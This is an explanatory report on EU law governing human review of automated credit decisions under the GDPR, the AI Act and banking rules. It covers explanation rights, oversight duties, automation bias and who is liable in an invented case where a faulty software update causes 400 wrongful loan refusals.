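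Consumer organisations could learn more by collecting many explanations from the same bank. Ten letters showing that the bank didn't count severance payments as income would be good evidence of a faulty rule. Refusal letters would be weaker evidence of discrimination, because they wouldn't show how the bank treated similar applicants it approved.

People who get a loan they can't afford, like Commonwealth Bank's overdraft customers, have little reason to ask for an explanation. Article 18 still protects them by barring the lender from later cancelling the loan, or changing it to the borrower's disadvantage, because the assessment was incorrect, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

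### Fines and court orders

German data protection authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain refusals. In May 2023, Berlin's commissioner announced a €300,000 fine against a bank that had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring method. In September 2025, Hamburg's commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and had not properly answered when they asked why.

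These fines were for missing explanations, so they don't show that either company's model was malfunctioning. Refusing an applicant with a good credit score and a high income is surprising, but a sound model might have done so based on other information.

A German court has demanded much more detail than the CJEU's judgment seems to require. Bauer and colleagues report that in 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight it gave each piece of data and what the score would have been without that piece.

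For the applicant at 12% in the earlier example, the bank would have to make three more calculations. Leaving out the debt collection gives 8%, leaving out the income gives 15%, and leaving out the card use gives 11%. The 8% is higher than the 6% in the letter because the software replaces the omitted value with values from other applicants, as SHAP does, and some of them have debts.

Filling such gaps may require personal data that the company collected to train the model, and the GDPR restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. The Bayreuth court did not discuss this conflict, but Bauer and colleagues argue that it effectively treated this use as lawful by ordering the calculation.

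### An independent body to explain credit scores

Bauer and colleagues propose an intermediary between applicants and the companies that score them. A bank or credit bureau would give the intermediary its model, training data and documentation in confidence. An applicant could then ask the intermediary why the bank refused a loan. The reply might show how much each fact contributed to the decision and what would have changed it. Specialists would check the automated explanations, especially in difficult cases, and regulators would get separate reports on how the model treats different groups.

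This would take the choice of explanation away from the bank, which has an interest in looking fair. It could also help with trade secrets. Bauer and colleagues point out that Austria's data protection authority can examine confidential information without showing it to the applicant. In Germany, applicants have to enforce this right in the civil courts, where secrecy orders don't stop the opposing party from seeing the information. Courts and authorities often lack the technical knowledge to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

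An intermediary that handled requests for many lenders might also notice faults that an individual applicant couldn't. If a coding error affected one refusal in 500, someone reading 10,000 explanations would see about 20 cases. But the staff would have to look for such patterns, and they wouldn't see the cases of applicants who never ask for an explanation.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that a public agency might be slow or lack expertise, and that a private company could be faster but might hesitate to criticise banks' models if the banks paid for its reports. They suggest regulatory oversight, audit standards and rotation to reduce this conflict of interest.

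A private intermediary would not relieve the bank or bureau of its own duty to explain under the GDPR. An applicant could therefore get two explanations, and any difference between them could expose the company to fines or claims for damages. This risk might discourage companies from joining voluntarily, even though applicants would want to know about any such difference.

The intermediary's legal status is also a problem. If it processed personal data on the bank's behalf, it would have to follow the bank's instructions and couldn't judge the model independently. Sharing responsibility with the bank would give it more freedom but also more legal duties. Because the CJEU assigned disputes over trade secrets to authorities and courts, a private intermediary probably couldn't make the final decision on what applicants may see.

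Storing many banks' models and customer data in one place would create a security risk. The copies would also have to stay current, and the intermediary's explanations of complex models could still be only approximate.

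## What EU law requires of the person who reviews a credit decision

EU law sets out when a person must take part in a credit decision and what that person must be able to do, but it places almost all of these duties on banks, credit bureaus and software firms rather than on individual loan officers or credit analysts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited fully automated credit decisions since 2018. The AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they won't apply to credit models until December 2027. Some banks also have an older duty under capital rules to use human review to find errors in their models.

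### Article 22 and meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). Refusing a loan counts as a significant effect.

A lender can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so applicants don't have to invoke it. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must also let the applicant contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene.

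Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee routinely apply the computer's result. Human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

This test covers the reviewer's role but not how well they perform it. An analyst who reads every file and is free to change any result is meaningfully involved, even if they are no better than chance at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

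### The SCHUFA judgment

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection and companies might circumvent Article 22, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The credit bureau, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

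Whether a bureau is making automated decisions depends on how staff at other companies use its scores, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. A bureau can ask its customers how they use its scores, but it can't watch their analysts at work. According to the law firm Michalsons, the EU court left the German court to decide whether an exemption in German law permits this kind of scoring.

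### Four reviewers

The German front-desk advisers in the HIIG case study see the result of a credit application as a traffic light. They can't change a red result and don't normally see the score behind it, so a refusal they pass on is still a fully automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers all automated processing, not just AI, so it applies even if the traffic light runs on fixed rules. If the applicant asks for human intervention, the bank must send the case to someone who can read the file and change the result.

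An officer who clears 200 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes per file, but may not divide the time evenly. If the officer spends half a minute on each of 190 files, about 38 minutes remain for each of the other ten. Those ten probably get a meaningful review and most of the 190 probably don't, although half a minute is long enough to confirm that an applicant is under 18. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so the bank can't use the ten careful reviews to justify the rest.

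Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have a low score from a credit bureau, and the bank refuses 194 of them. It also refuses 300 of the 800 applicants with good scores, for other reasons. The score and the decision agree in only 69% of all cases, but a low score leads to refusal 97% of the time. The 97% figure matters more here because the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The CJEU did not set a percentage.

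The bank might reply that its analysts read each file and simply agree with the bureau. It could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of files. If the analysts still refuse about 97% of the low-scoring applicants, they probably aren't relying much on the score. If they refuse only 60%, many of the refusals depend on the score, and the bank's own refusals may also count as fully automated, even if its analysts have formal authority to decide otherwise.

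A reviewer who sees only refusals may be meaningfully involved in every one of those cases, but would never see wrong approvals like those at Commonwealth Bank. The law encourages this arrangement, because most people who ask for human intervention are people the bank has refused.

The reviewer is also badly placed to notice discrimination, because refusals alone don't show whether women are refused at a higher rate than men. Suppose the reviewer sees refusals of 60 women and 40 men. The refusal rate is 10% for both if 600 women and 400 men applied, but 20% for women and about 6% for men if 300 women and 700 men applied.

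### Which credit systems are high-risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission interprets this category in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A bank can't avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The Act requires human oversight of systems because they are high-risk.

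The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. Systems that profile people do not qualify, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Estimating someone's risk of default from their personal data is profiling, so the exemption rarely covers credit models.

The table shows how the draft would classify some systems that lenders use.

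| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores people for consumer credit or mortgages, as a number, ranking or label | Yes |
| Produces a credit bureau's scores, which lenders buy | Yes |
| Assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one process | Yes |
| Only sets the price | No |
| Assesses companies from business data | No |
| Only values the collateral | No |
| Handles complaints about refusals | No |
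| Only calculates the bank's capital requirements | No |
| Scores people only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No |

Some of these exclusions could make malfunctions harder to detect. A bank could use AI to sort complaints about refusals without giving anyone the oversight abilities the Act otherwise requires, even though complaints may be the first sign of a fault. To stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts, the European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if they jointly influence a decision about a person.

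The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 and cover only classification, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Guidance on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems is due later. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't bind the courts, though national authorities will probably follow them.

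### The delay to December 2027

Lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk credit systems to 2 December 2027 partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

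The exemption for systems already in use may keep many credit models outside the rules for longer. The European Union's amending regulation describes this exemption by type of system, so a software firm that sells a credit model to one bank in November 2027 could apparently sell the same design to other banks in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

This gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, which is unfortunate because models can become outdated. The European Commission's draft cites existing banking rules on material changes to models as a guide to what counts as a significant design change. Correcting a wrong date in the code probably wouldn't count, but rebuilding a model from new data might.

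The amending regulation also weakened a training duty that already applies. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to make their best efforts to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy", and the EU says explicitly that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Some German bank staff didn't know whether their traffic light used AI. A bank could probably meet this duty by offering them a short online course, even if they still didn't know afterwards.

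### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to protect the bank's profits. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or tell the deployer which ones to put in place. These measures must give the people assigned to oversight five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

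Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, which includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Of the EU requirements, this is the closest to a duty to detect malfunctions. People can detect some faults. In the FCA's credit card experiment, nearly everyone caught a false debt record, but at most about half noticed that the algorithm had ignored a high income. The child-abuse hotline staff also followed wrong scores less often than right ones, though they may not have realised that the tool was faulty.

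Training would not have helped a loan officer see Equifax's date error in a single credit report. A bank could still meet Article 14's oversight requirement by assigning oversight to more than one group. Analysts could look for faults visible in individual files, while another team monitored the whole loan book. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so it seems to allow this.

The people overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk directly. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of automation bias, which include the context in which people work. For example, a software firm can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time an officer has for each file.

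The experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough. Bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study were warned, but still relied on a discriminatory system as much as on a fair one. Many participants in the FCA's experiment accepted bad logic although they knew the algorithm could make errors. Neither experiment compared people who got a warning with people who didn't, so the warnings may have had some effect.

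The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. Such tools can mislead reviewers. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, explanations made people much more likely to give up a right answer when the model was wrong. A provider would need to test its tools on faulty outputs to find out whether they help.

Reviewers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The German risk analysts can do this, but the front-desk advisers can't. Reviewers who have this power may still use it mostly in one direction. The Chinese loan officers overturned many of the model's refusals but rarely refused anyone it had approved.

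Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. A factory robot is usually safe once stopped, but a safe state is less obvious for a credit model, since refusing everyone and approving everyone would both do harm. Suppose a bank gets 400 applications a day and has 20 analysts who can each handle two. If someone stops the model, the queue grows by 360 applications a day and reaches 3,600 after ten working days. Staff will hesitate to stop the model unless the bank has a fallback, such as a simple scorecard.

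### What the bank must do under Article 26

Article 26 covers the deployer, which for most loans is the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The front-desk advisers could not fill this role without more authority. The risk analysts probably could, if the bank taught them how its model works and where it tends to fail. An officer with 200 files a day may have the competence and authority but would need more support, such as more colleagues or fewer files.

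The Act does not specify how much training reviewers need or how many files they can be assigned. The EU's amending regulation added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must publish guidelines, so banks may eventually get an answer.

Deployers must also monitor how a high-risk system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The Act has no equivalent provision for the duty to assign competent people.

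The amending regulation adds Article 4a, which allows deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. A bank could, for example, check whether its model refuses too many people from an ethnic minority. The article doesn't require deployers to check for bias. Banks did not need this permission to compare approval rates by sex or age, which are not special categories of data under the GDPR.

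### Older rules for banks' own models

Some banks have been required to look for model errors for more than a decade. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, which has applied since 2014, a bank must hold enough capital to absorb losses on its loans. It can use its own models to estimate the risk of those loans if its supervisor permits it.

Article 174 sets conditions for using statistical models to assign borrowers or loans to risk grades. The bank must complement the model with human judgment and oversight. Its review procedures must aim to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses, and reviewers must consider relevant information the model leaves out. The bank must also document how it combines human judgment with the model's results.

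This requirement is more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR, which a bank can satisfy without anyone looking for errors. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation also requires banks to record overrides and analyse how the overridden loans performed, including the results for each person responsible. This analysis would have been useful in several of the field studies, because it can show whether an analyst's overrides are any good, at least for loans the bank granted.

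Article 174 doesn't cover credit bureaus, lenders that aren't banks, or banks that calculate their capital with the regulator's standard percentages. Its purpose is to make sure that banks hold enough capital. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans of €10,000 each and loses 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults. If its model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, the bank expects to lose €225,000. If 8% default, it loses €360,000. A supervisor has good reason to worry about a model that underestimates losses in this way. If the model instead leads the bank to refuse good applicants, the bank makes no loans to them and has no losses on those loans to cover.

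The rules can still help applicants indirectly. A bank that uses its own ratings to calculate capital must also give those ratings an essential role in its lending decisions, a requirement known as the use test. Correcting a fault in the ratings can therefore correct lending decisions. Under the European Commission's draft, a system used for both purposes is high-risk, but a separate system that only calculates capital is not, even if its output feeds into a credit score.

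The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, issued guidelines on loan origination and monitoring in 2020. They cover more lenders because they apply to banks whether or not they use their own capital models. Under them, a bank that uses automated models to make credit decisions should understand the models' data, assumptions and limitations, regularly check the quality of their output, and have procedures for overriding them and escalating problems. Similar checks could have exposed the fault in Commonwealth Bank's calculator. However, the guidelines are not binding in the way a regulation is, and national supervisors can decline to apply them if they explain why.

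### Four conditions for effective oversight

Neither the AI Act nor the banking rules define effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome (causal power), enough knowledge to see what needs changing (epistemic access), control over their own attention and actions (self-control), and intentions that fit the role (fitting intentions).

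The table applies the conditions to the two German jobs. The second column is based partly on how Sterz and colleagues match the conditions to the Act.

| Condition | Main basis in the AI Act | Front-desk adviser | Risk analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override, stopping the system, authority | Can only request a second look | Can approve or refuse |
| Epistemic access | Understanding, interpretation, training | Knows the customer but usually sees only a colour | Sees the rating and the full file |
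| Self-control | Override, awareness of automation bias | Not studied | One or two cases a day, so probably enough time |
| Fitting intentions | Little direct basis | May want to help the customer | May fear blame for defaults more than for wrong refusals |

The lending studies suggest that the last two conditions matter a great deal. At the Chinese lender, officers contributed less at busy times, which may be a problem of self-control. They also contributed much less when the borrower came from their own province, which looks more like a problem of intentions. The same officers, with the same authority, handled both groups of loans. A bank could give its reviewers every power in Article 14 and still pay them in a way that discourages them from looking for faults.

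Sterz and colleagues warn that a person who both uses a system to make decisions and oversees it may have incompatible goals. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved is supposed to finish the file, which conflicts with an overseer's duty to stop and ask why a result looks odd. A bank could assign oversight to someone else, but that person might not have contact with the customers who provide the best evidence of a fault.

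Having to justify their decisions may make reviewers more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. If each override takes 20 minutes of paperwork and each confirmation takes none, an analyst with ten doubtful cases a week can save more than three hours by agreeing with the model. Requiring a short note for both overrides and confirmations would remove much of this incentive.

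The same paper notes that Article 14's list of abilities includes understanding the system's output but does not mention its input. This omission is especially relevant to credit because comparing the inputs with the applicant's documents is one of the few ways a reviewer can catch a malfunction in a single file, such as the $0 for housing costs at Commonwealth Bank.

The four conditions are a conceptual proposal with no measure of success. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that how much effectiveness is enough depends on the context, and they leave that question open. An analyst could meet all four conditions to a reasonable degree and still miss 40% of the visible faults. The AI Act sets no minimum hit rate either, so courts may have to decide case by case whether oversight was effective. Training certificates would show a court that a bank had prepared its reviewers, but results from tests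 with planted faulty files would be better evidence that the reviewers could detect faults.

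## Who answers under EU law when human review fails

EU law places far more responsibility for a failed review on companies than on the reviewers. Refused applicants may still get nothing, because fines go to the state and every route to compensation has obstacles. An invented case shows who is responsible for what.

In January 2028, a software vendor launches an AI system that reads payslips and estimates each applicant's risk of default. A bank buys it and has eight officers confirm or change its recommendations. Each officer handles 200 files a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per file. In March, the vendor installs a faulty update. On payslips from one payroll program, the system now reads the tax deducted as monthly income, so someone who earns €3,200 appears to earn €640. It recommends refusing these applicants, and the officers confirm the refusals. After a week,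 one officer opens a payslip, sees the mistake and emails a manager, who does nothing for three weeks. By then the bank has refused 400 people, about 100 a week, that it would have accepted based on their real income.

The AI Act's exemption for older systems does not cover this system because of its launch date. If it did, the 400 would have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

### What the vendor and the bank answer for

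The vendor is the provider, so it answers for the product. It must make the system accurate enough for its purpose, explain its limits, design it so people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after the sale. Testing the update on 1,000 old payslips would probably have turned up at least a dozen of the affected kind.

The bank is the deployer and answers for how it uses the system. Besides assigning competent reviewers, it must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an official text of the Act. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty probably doesn't cover this failure, because the payslips were correct and the vendor's software misread them. The bank is most open to blame for the amount of time it gave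 its officers to review applications.

These duties are separate, so both companies can be in breach at once.

The bank would take on the vendor's duties if it became the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways this can happen. The bank might put its own name on the system, although the contract can leave the duties with the vendor. It might substantially modify the system, for instance by retraining it for a purpose the vendor never assessed. Or it might use a document reader meant for filing invoices to assess borrowers, which would make the system high-risk when it wasn't before.

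The vendor then stops being the provider of that particular system but must still help the bank. Since July 2026, the Act has expressly required it to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. If the vendor knew that its software often misread certain payslips, it would have to tell the bank. The vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so a bank that repurposes a cheap document reader could be responsible for software it can't inspect.

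### Stopping the system and reporting the fault

The officer's email may be the most important document in the case, because 300 of the 400 refusals came after it. A bank must suspend a high-risk system, and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, once it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An error that misstates people's income and leads to loan refusals arguably endangers their right to data protection. The bank might reply that it complied with financial governance rules, but under the Act such compliance clearly satisfies only the monitoring duty, not the duty to suspend.

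Reporting a "serious incident" is a separate duty. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a loan denied because of an incorrect credit score as an example of indirect harm. But the draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale, such as a scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or have names from a certain region.

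It's unclear whether 400 misread payslips would qualify. An error that affects everyone paid through one payroll program looks like bad luck. It would look much more like the draft's example if most of the companies using that program were cleaning companies with immigrant staff.

If the incident is reportable, the vendor must report it within 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the bank becomes aware of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which involves harm across several EU countries. If a manager doesn't act on an email for three weeks, the deadline could therefore pass before the vendor hears of the problem.

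The vendor must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This could discourage it from reversing the update immediately. The safest course is for the bank to stop using the system while the vendor keeps a copy of the faulty version and notifies the authorities the same day.

### Fines

Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Act's penalty rules as reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. If the bank has a turnover of €2 billion and the vendor is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, the bank's maximum fine is €60 million and the vendor's is €600,000, even though the vendor's update caused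 the error.

These are maximums, and the authorities must consider the circumstances, including how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the company was negligent, and whether it reported the problem itself. A bank that had stopped the system after the first 100 refusals would be in a much better position. The list of breaches that carry these maximums includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the vendor's reporting duty under Article 73, so the penalty for a vendor that fails to report may depend on national law.

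The bank could also face a fine under the GDPR, which requires it to keep personal data accurate. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. In the 2023 Deutsche Wohnen case, the EU's highest court ruled that an authority can fine a company without first identifying the employee who broke the rules, as long as the breach was intentional or negligent. The regulator would therefore not need to establish which of the eight officers was at fault.

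### Whether the automation-bias rule targets the right company

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act's rule on making reviewers aware of automation bias applies to the vendor, although the bank controls many of the causes of that bias. In this case, the vendor could have displayed the payslip next to the income figure, but only the bank could have given the officers more time to look at it.

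Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the rule as a duty to notify, which they could satisfy with a paragraph in the manual. A vendor might also protect itself by designing the system to flag its outputs as uncertain, so that reviewers override too many rather than too few. The unnecessary overrides would then harm the bank and its applicants.

Article 26 arguably fills the gap already, because it requires the bank to give reviewers the necessary training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves think banks must help reviewers stay aware of automation bias as far as the banks control its causes. That reading makes sense, since training that ignored the only bias the Act names would hardly be adequate, but Article 26 doesn't mention bias and a court might disagree. There is also a practical reason to start with vendors, because if 50 banks use the same system,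 improving its screen helps the reviewers at all of them.

Enforcement is the harder problem because awareness is a state of mind, and a single decision rarely shows that automation bias affected it. Experiments can measure the bias. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians in which 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance were attributable to automation bias. But that randomised crossover study compared the same people under different conditions, and a bank has no such comparison for its past decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable evidence for now. An expert could, for example, check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

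The 400 refusals would be easier to judge than most cases because there are so many decisions to examine and the payslips show the correct income. An expert could give the officers similar files, with the same two and a half minutes for each, and hide the system's recommendation from half the officers. If officers caught the wrong income in 40% of files without the recommendation and 5% with it, automation bias would be a good explanation. If they caught 5% either way, workload would be a better explanation, and the bank rather than the vendor would bear more of the responsibility.

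Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. The European Union amended it in July 2026 but left the rule on automation bias unchanged.

### Managers and officers

The AI Act's fines apply to "operators", such as providers and deployers. Neither the manager who ignored the email nor the officers are providers or deployers.

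Senior managers are accountable mainly under banking and company law. EU banking law makes the management body accountable for the bank's governance, and supervisors can act against unfit directors. The bank can also sue directors who breached their duty of care, but any damages go to the bank, not the applicants. Britain has stricter rules on the personal responsibility of senior managers. The manager in this case may be too junior for these rules to apply and would probably answer only to the employer.

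Officers are even less exposed to liability. They have no contract with the applicants, and under the GDPR the bank, as controller, is responsible for what officers do with the data. In a 2024 case about the legal database juris, the EU's highest court ruled that a controller can't escape liability just by claiming that someone acting under its authority made a mistake. So the bank can't defend itself by saying that its officers should have read the payslips.

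The bank might try to recover its losses from the officers, but German labour courts limit how much it can recover. An employee usually pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the loss only for gross negligence or intent. Confirming files at a pace the employer set would be hard to call gross negligence.

Workplace discipline is separate from legal liability, so a bank can reprimand an officer, or in some cases withhold a bonus, without showing that any applicant lost money. It can do so because the officer missed errors or because the officer challenged too many files and fell behind. Employment law sets limits, especially on dismissal, and the AI Act lets countries give workers stronger protection where employers use AI. The bank can also use the logs that help applicants prove their case to see which officer confirmed each refusal. In Germany,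 the works council, which represents employees, has a say in technology that can monitor their performance.

### What the 400 can claim

The AI Act does not give the 400 a right to damages, so they need another law to claim compensation. They can complain to the authorities, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

| Route | Who might pay | What each applicant must prove | Main obstacle |
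|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | Bank, sometimes vendor | A breach, damage, and a causal link | Many have no clear loss |
| Anti-discrimination law | Bank | Facts that suggest discrimination | The error may affect all groups equally |
| Duties before a contract | Bank | Breach of a duty of care and a resulting loss | The bank is generally free to refuse a loan |
| National tort law | Bank or vendor | Usually fault, damage and a causal link | Some countries rarely compensate purely financial loss |
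| Product liability | Vendor | A defect, a covered type of damage, and a causal link | A lost loan is probably not covered |

The GDPR is probably the applicant's best route to compensation. The breach is fairly easy to show, because an applicant who asks for a copy of their data will see an income of €640. The law then presumes the bank was at fault unless it proves it was in no way responsible. The applicant must still prove damage. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court ruled that a breach alone isn't enough, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

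Suppose an applicant borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for four years at 11% interest, when the bank would have charged 7%. The monthly payment rises from about €239 to €258, an extra cost of roughly €910 over the four years. If 150 of the 400 did this, together they lost about €137,000. Someone who instead gave up on a new kitchen has no obvious financial loss and would have to prove distress or other non-material harm.

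An applicant must also show that the breach caused the loss. If the breach is the inaccurate income, the bank can rerun the file with an income of €3,200 and see whether the estimated risk falls below its cut-off. Causation is harder to show if the applicant argues instead that the officers' hurried review made the refusal an unlawful automated decision, because a careful officer might have refused the loan too.

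The vendor is harder to hold liable under the GDPR. A vendor that hosts the system and processes applicants' data for the bank is liable only if it broke the specific duties of a processor or ignored the bank's instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier considered whether the vendor's oversight duties make it jointly responsible for the data. They concluded that a company that merely supplies the system has no influence on how its customer processes data, so they don't think it shares that responsibility without a specific contract.

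Anti-discrimination law helps only if the error affected a protected group more than others. In four weeks the officers handled about 32,000 files. Suppose half came from women, and 300 of the 400 affected applicants were women because the payroll program involved was common in nursing. The error would have denied loans to 1.9% of female applicants but only 0.6% of male applicants, a gap of about ten standard errors. Under EU law on equal treatment in services, figures like these could shift the burden of proof to the bank, which would struggle to justify a reading error. Under the amended Act, public equality bodies can also request the system's documentation through the authority that enforces the Act.

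Contract law offers the 400 less because they never got a contract. German law recognises duties of care during negotiations, and the bank is liable for its staff. But the bank generally has no duty to lend, and damages usually cover wasted costs, such as a valuation fee, rather than the benefits of the loan.

Tort law, which covers harm outside a contract, varies greatly by country. Germany's basic rule protects health, property and similar rights but doesn't cover purely financial loss, so an applicant would usually have to show that the bank or vendor broke a law meant to protect people like them. It isn't settled whether the AI Act is such a law. French courts can compensate financial loss caused by ordinary fault, and can award part of the loss when someone lost only a chance of a better outcome. An applicant who had an 80% chance of getting the cheaper loan might recover about €730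 of the €910.

The bank can try to pass its costs on to the vendor through their contract. Bauer, a compliance consultant, argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether the human fallback behind an AI system is real. In his model, a vendor's promise to pay the actual loss may not be enough, because the bank can't always prove that the vendor failed. If the bank would lose €200,000 and could prove the failure only half the time, it would need a promise of €400,000 to break even on average (200,000 ÷ 0.5). Some courts would refuse to enforce a payment so far above the loss.

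### The withdrawn directive and the new one

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that it has no successor.

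The proposal's withdrawal may have hurt the 400 less than it seems, because the proposal was not meant to cover damage that resulted from a human decision where the AI had only given advice. The bank could have argued that its officers made the decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did.

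The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national rules. It treats software as a product and, as Bauer notes, includes duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that help claimants when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. These would be very useful against the vendor, but the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. Its preamble says that purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. If one of the 400 developed diagnosed depression, that person could try to claim, but would still have to persuade a court that a credit model is defective under a law concerned with safety.

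### Whether reviewers absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Whether loan officers fit this description depends on what they controlled and knew, what authority they had, and whether anyone punishes them.

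The officers had little control over the failure. They didn't write the update, design the screen or set the number of files. Each officer could decide whether to confirm a refusal, but had to make that decision 200 times a day.

The officers could have known about the error, because the payslip was available and showed the right income. That makes the argument weaker here than for a fault like Equifax's that left no trace in the file. But each officer saw only about 50 affected files among 4,000, or one in 80, and nobody had told them that an update had changed how the system read payslips. One of the eight officers noticed the error after a week, so detection was possible, but the bank could hardly count on it.

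The officers had the authority to override a recommendation but not to stop the system. The officer who found the error told a manager, which was probably all she could do. If nobody on duty had the power to stop the system, the fault lies in how the bank organised oversight.

The evidence is weakest on whether reviewers are punished. In the failures at Equifax, Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank, the companies paid the penalties and compensation, and German data protection authorities fined lenders rather than their staff. Workplace discipline leaves few public records, though, so reviewers may be punished more than these cases suggest. The outcome can also differ when someone dies. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

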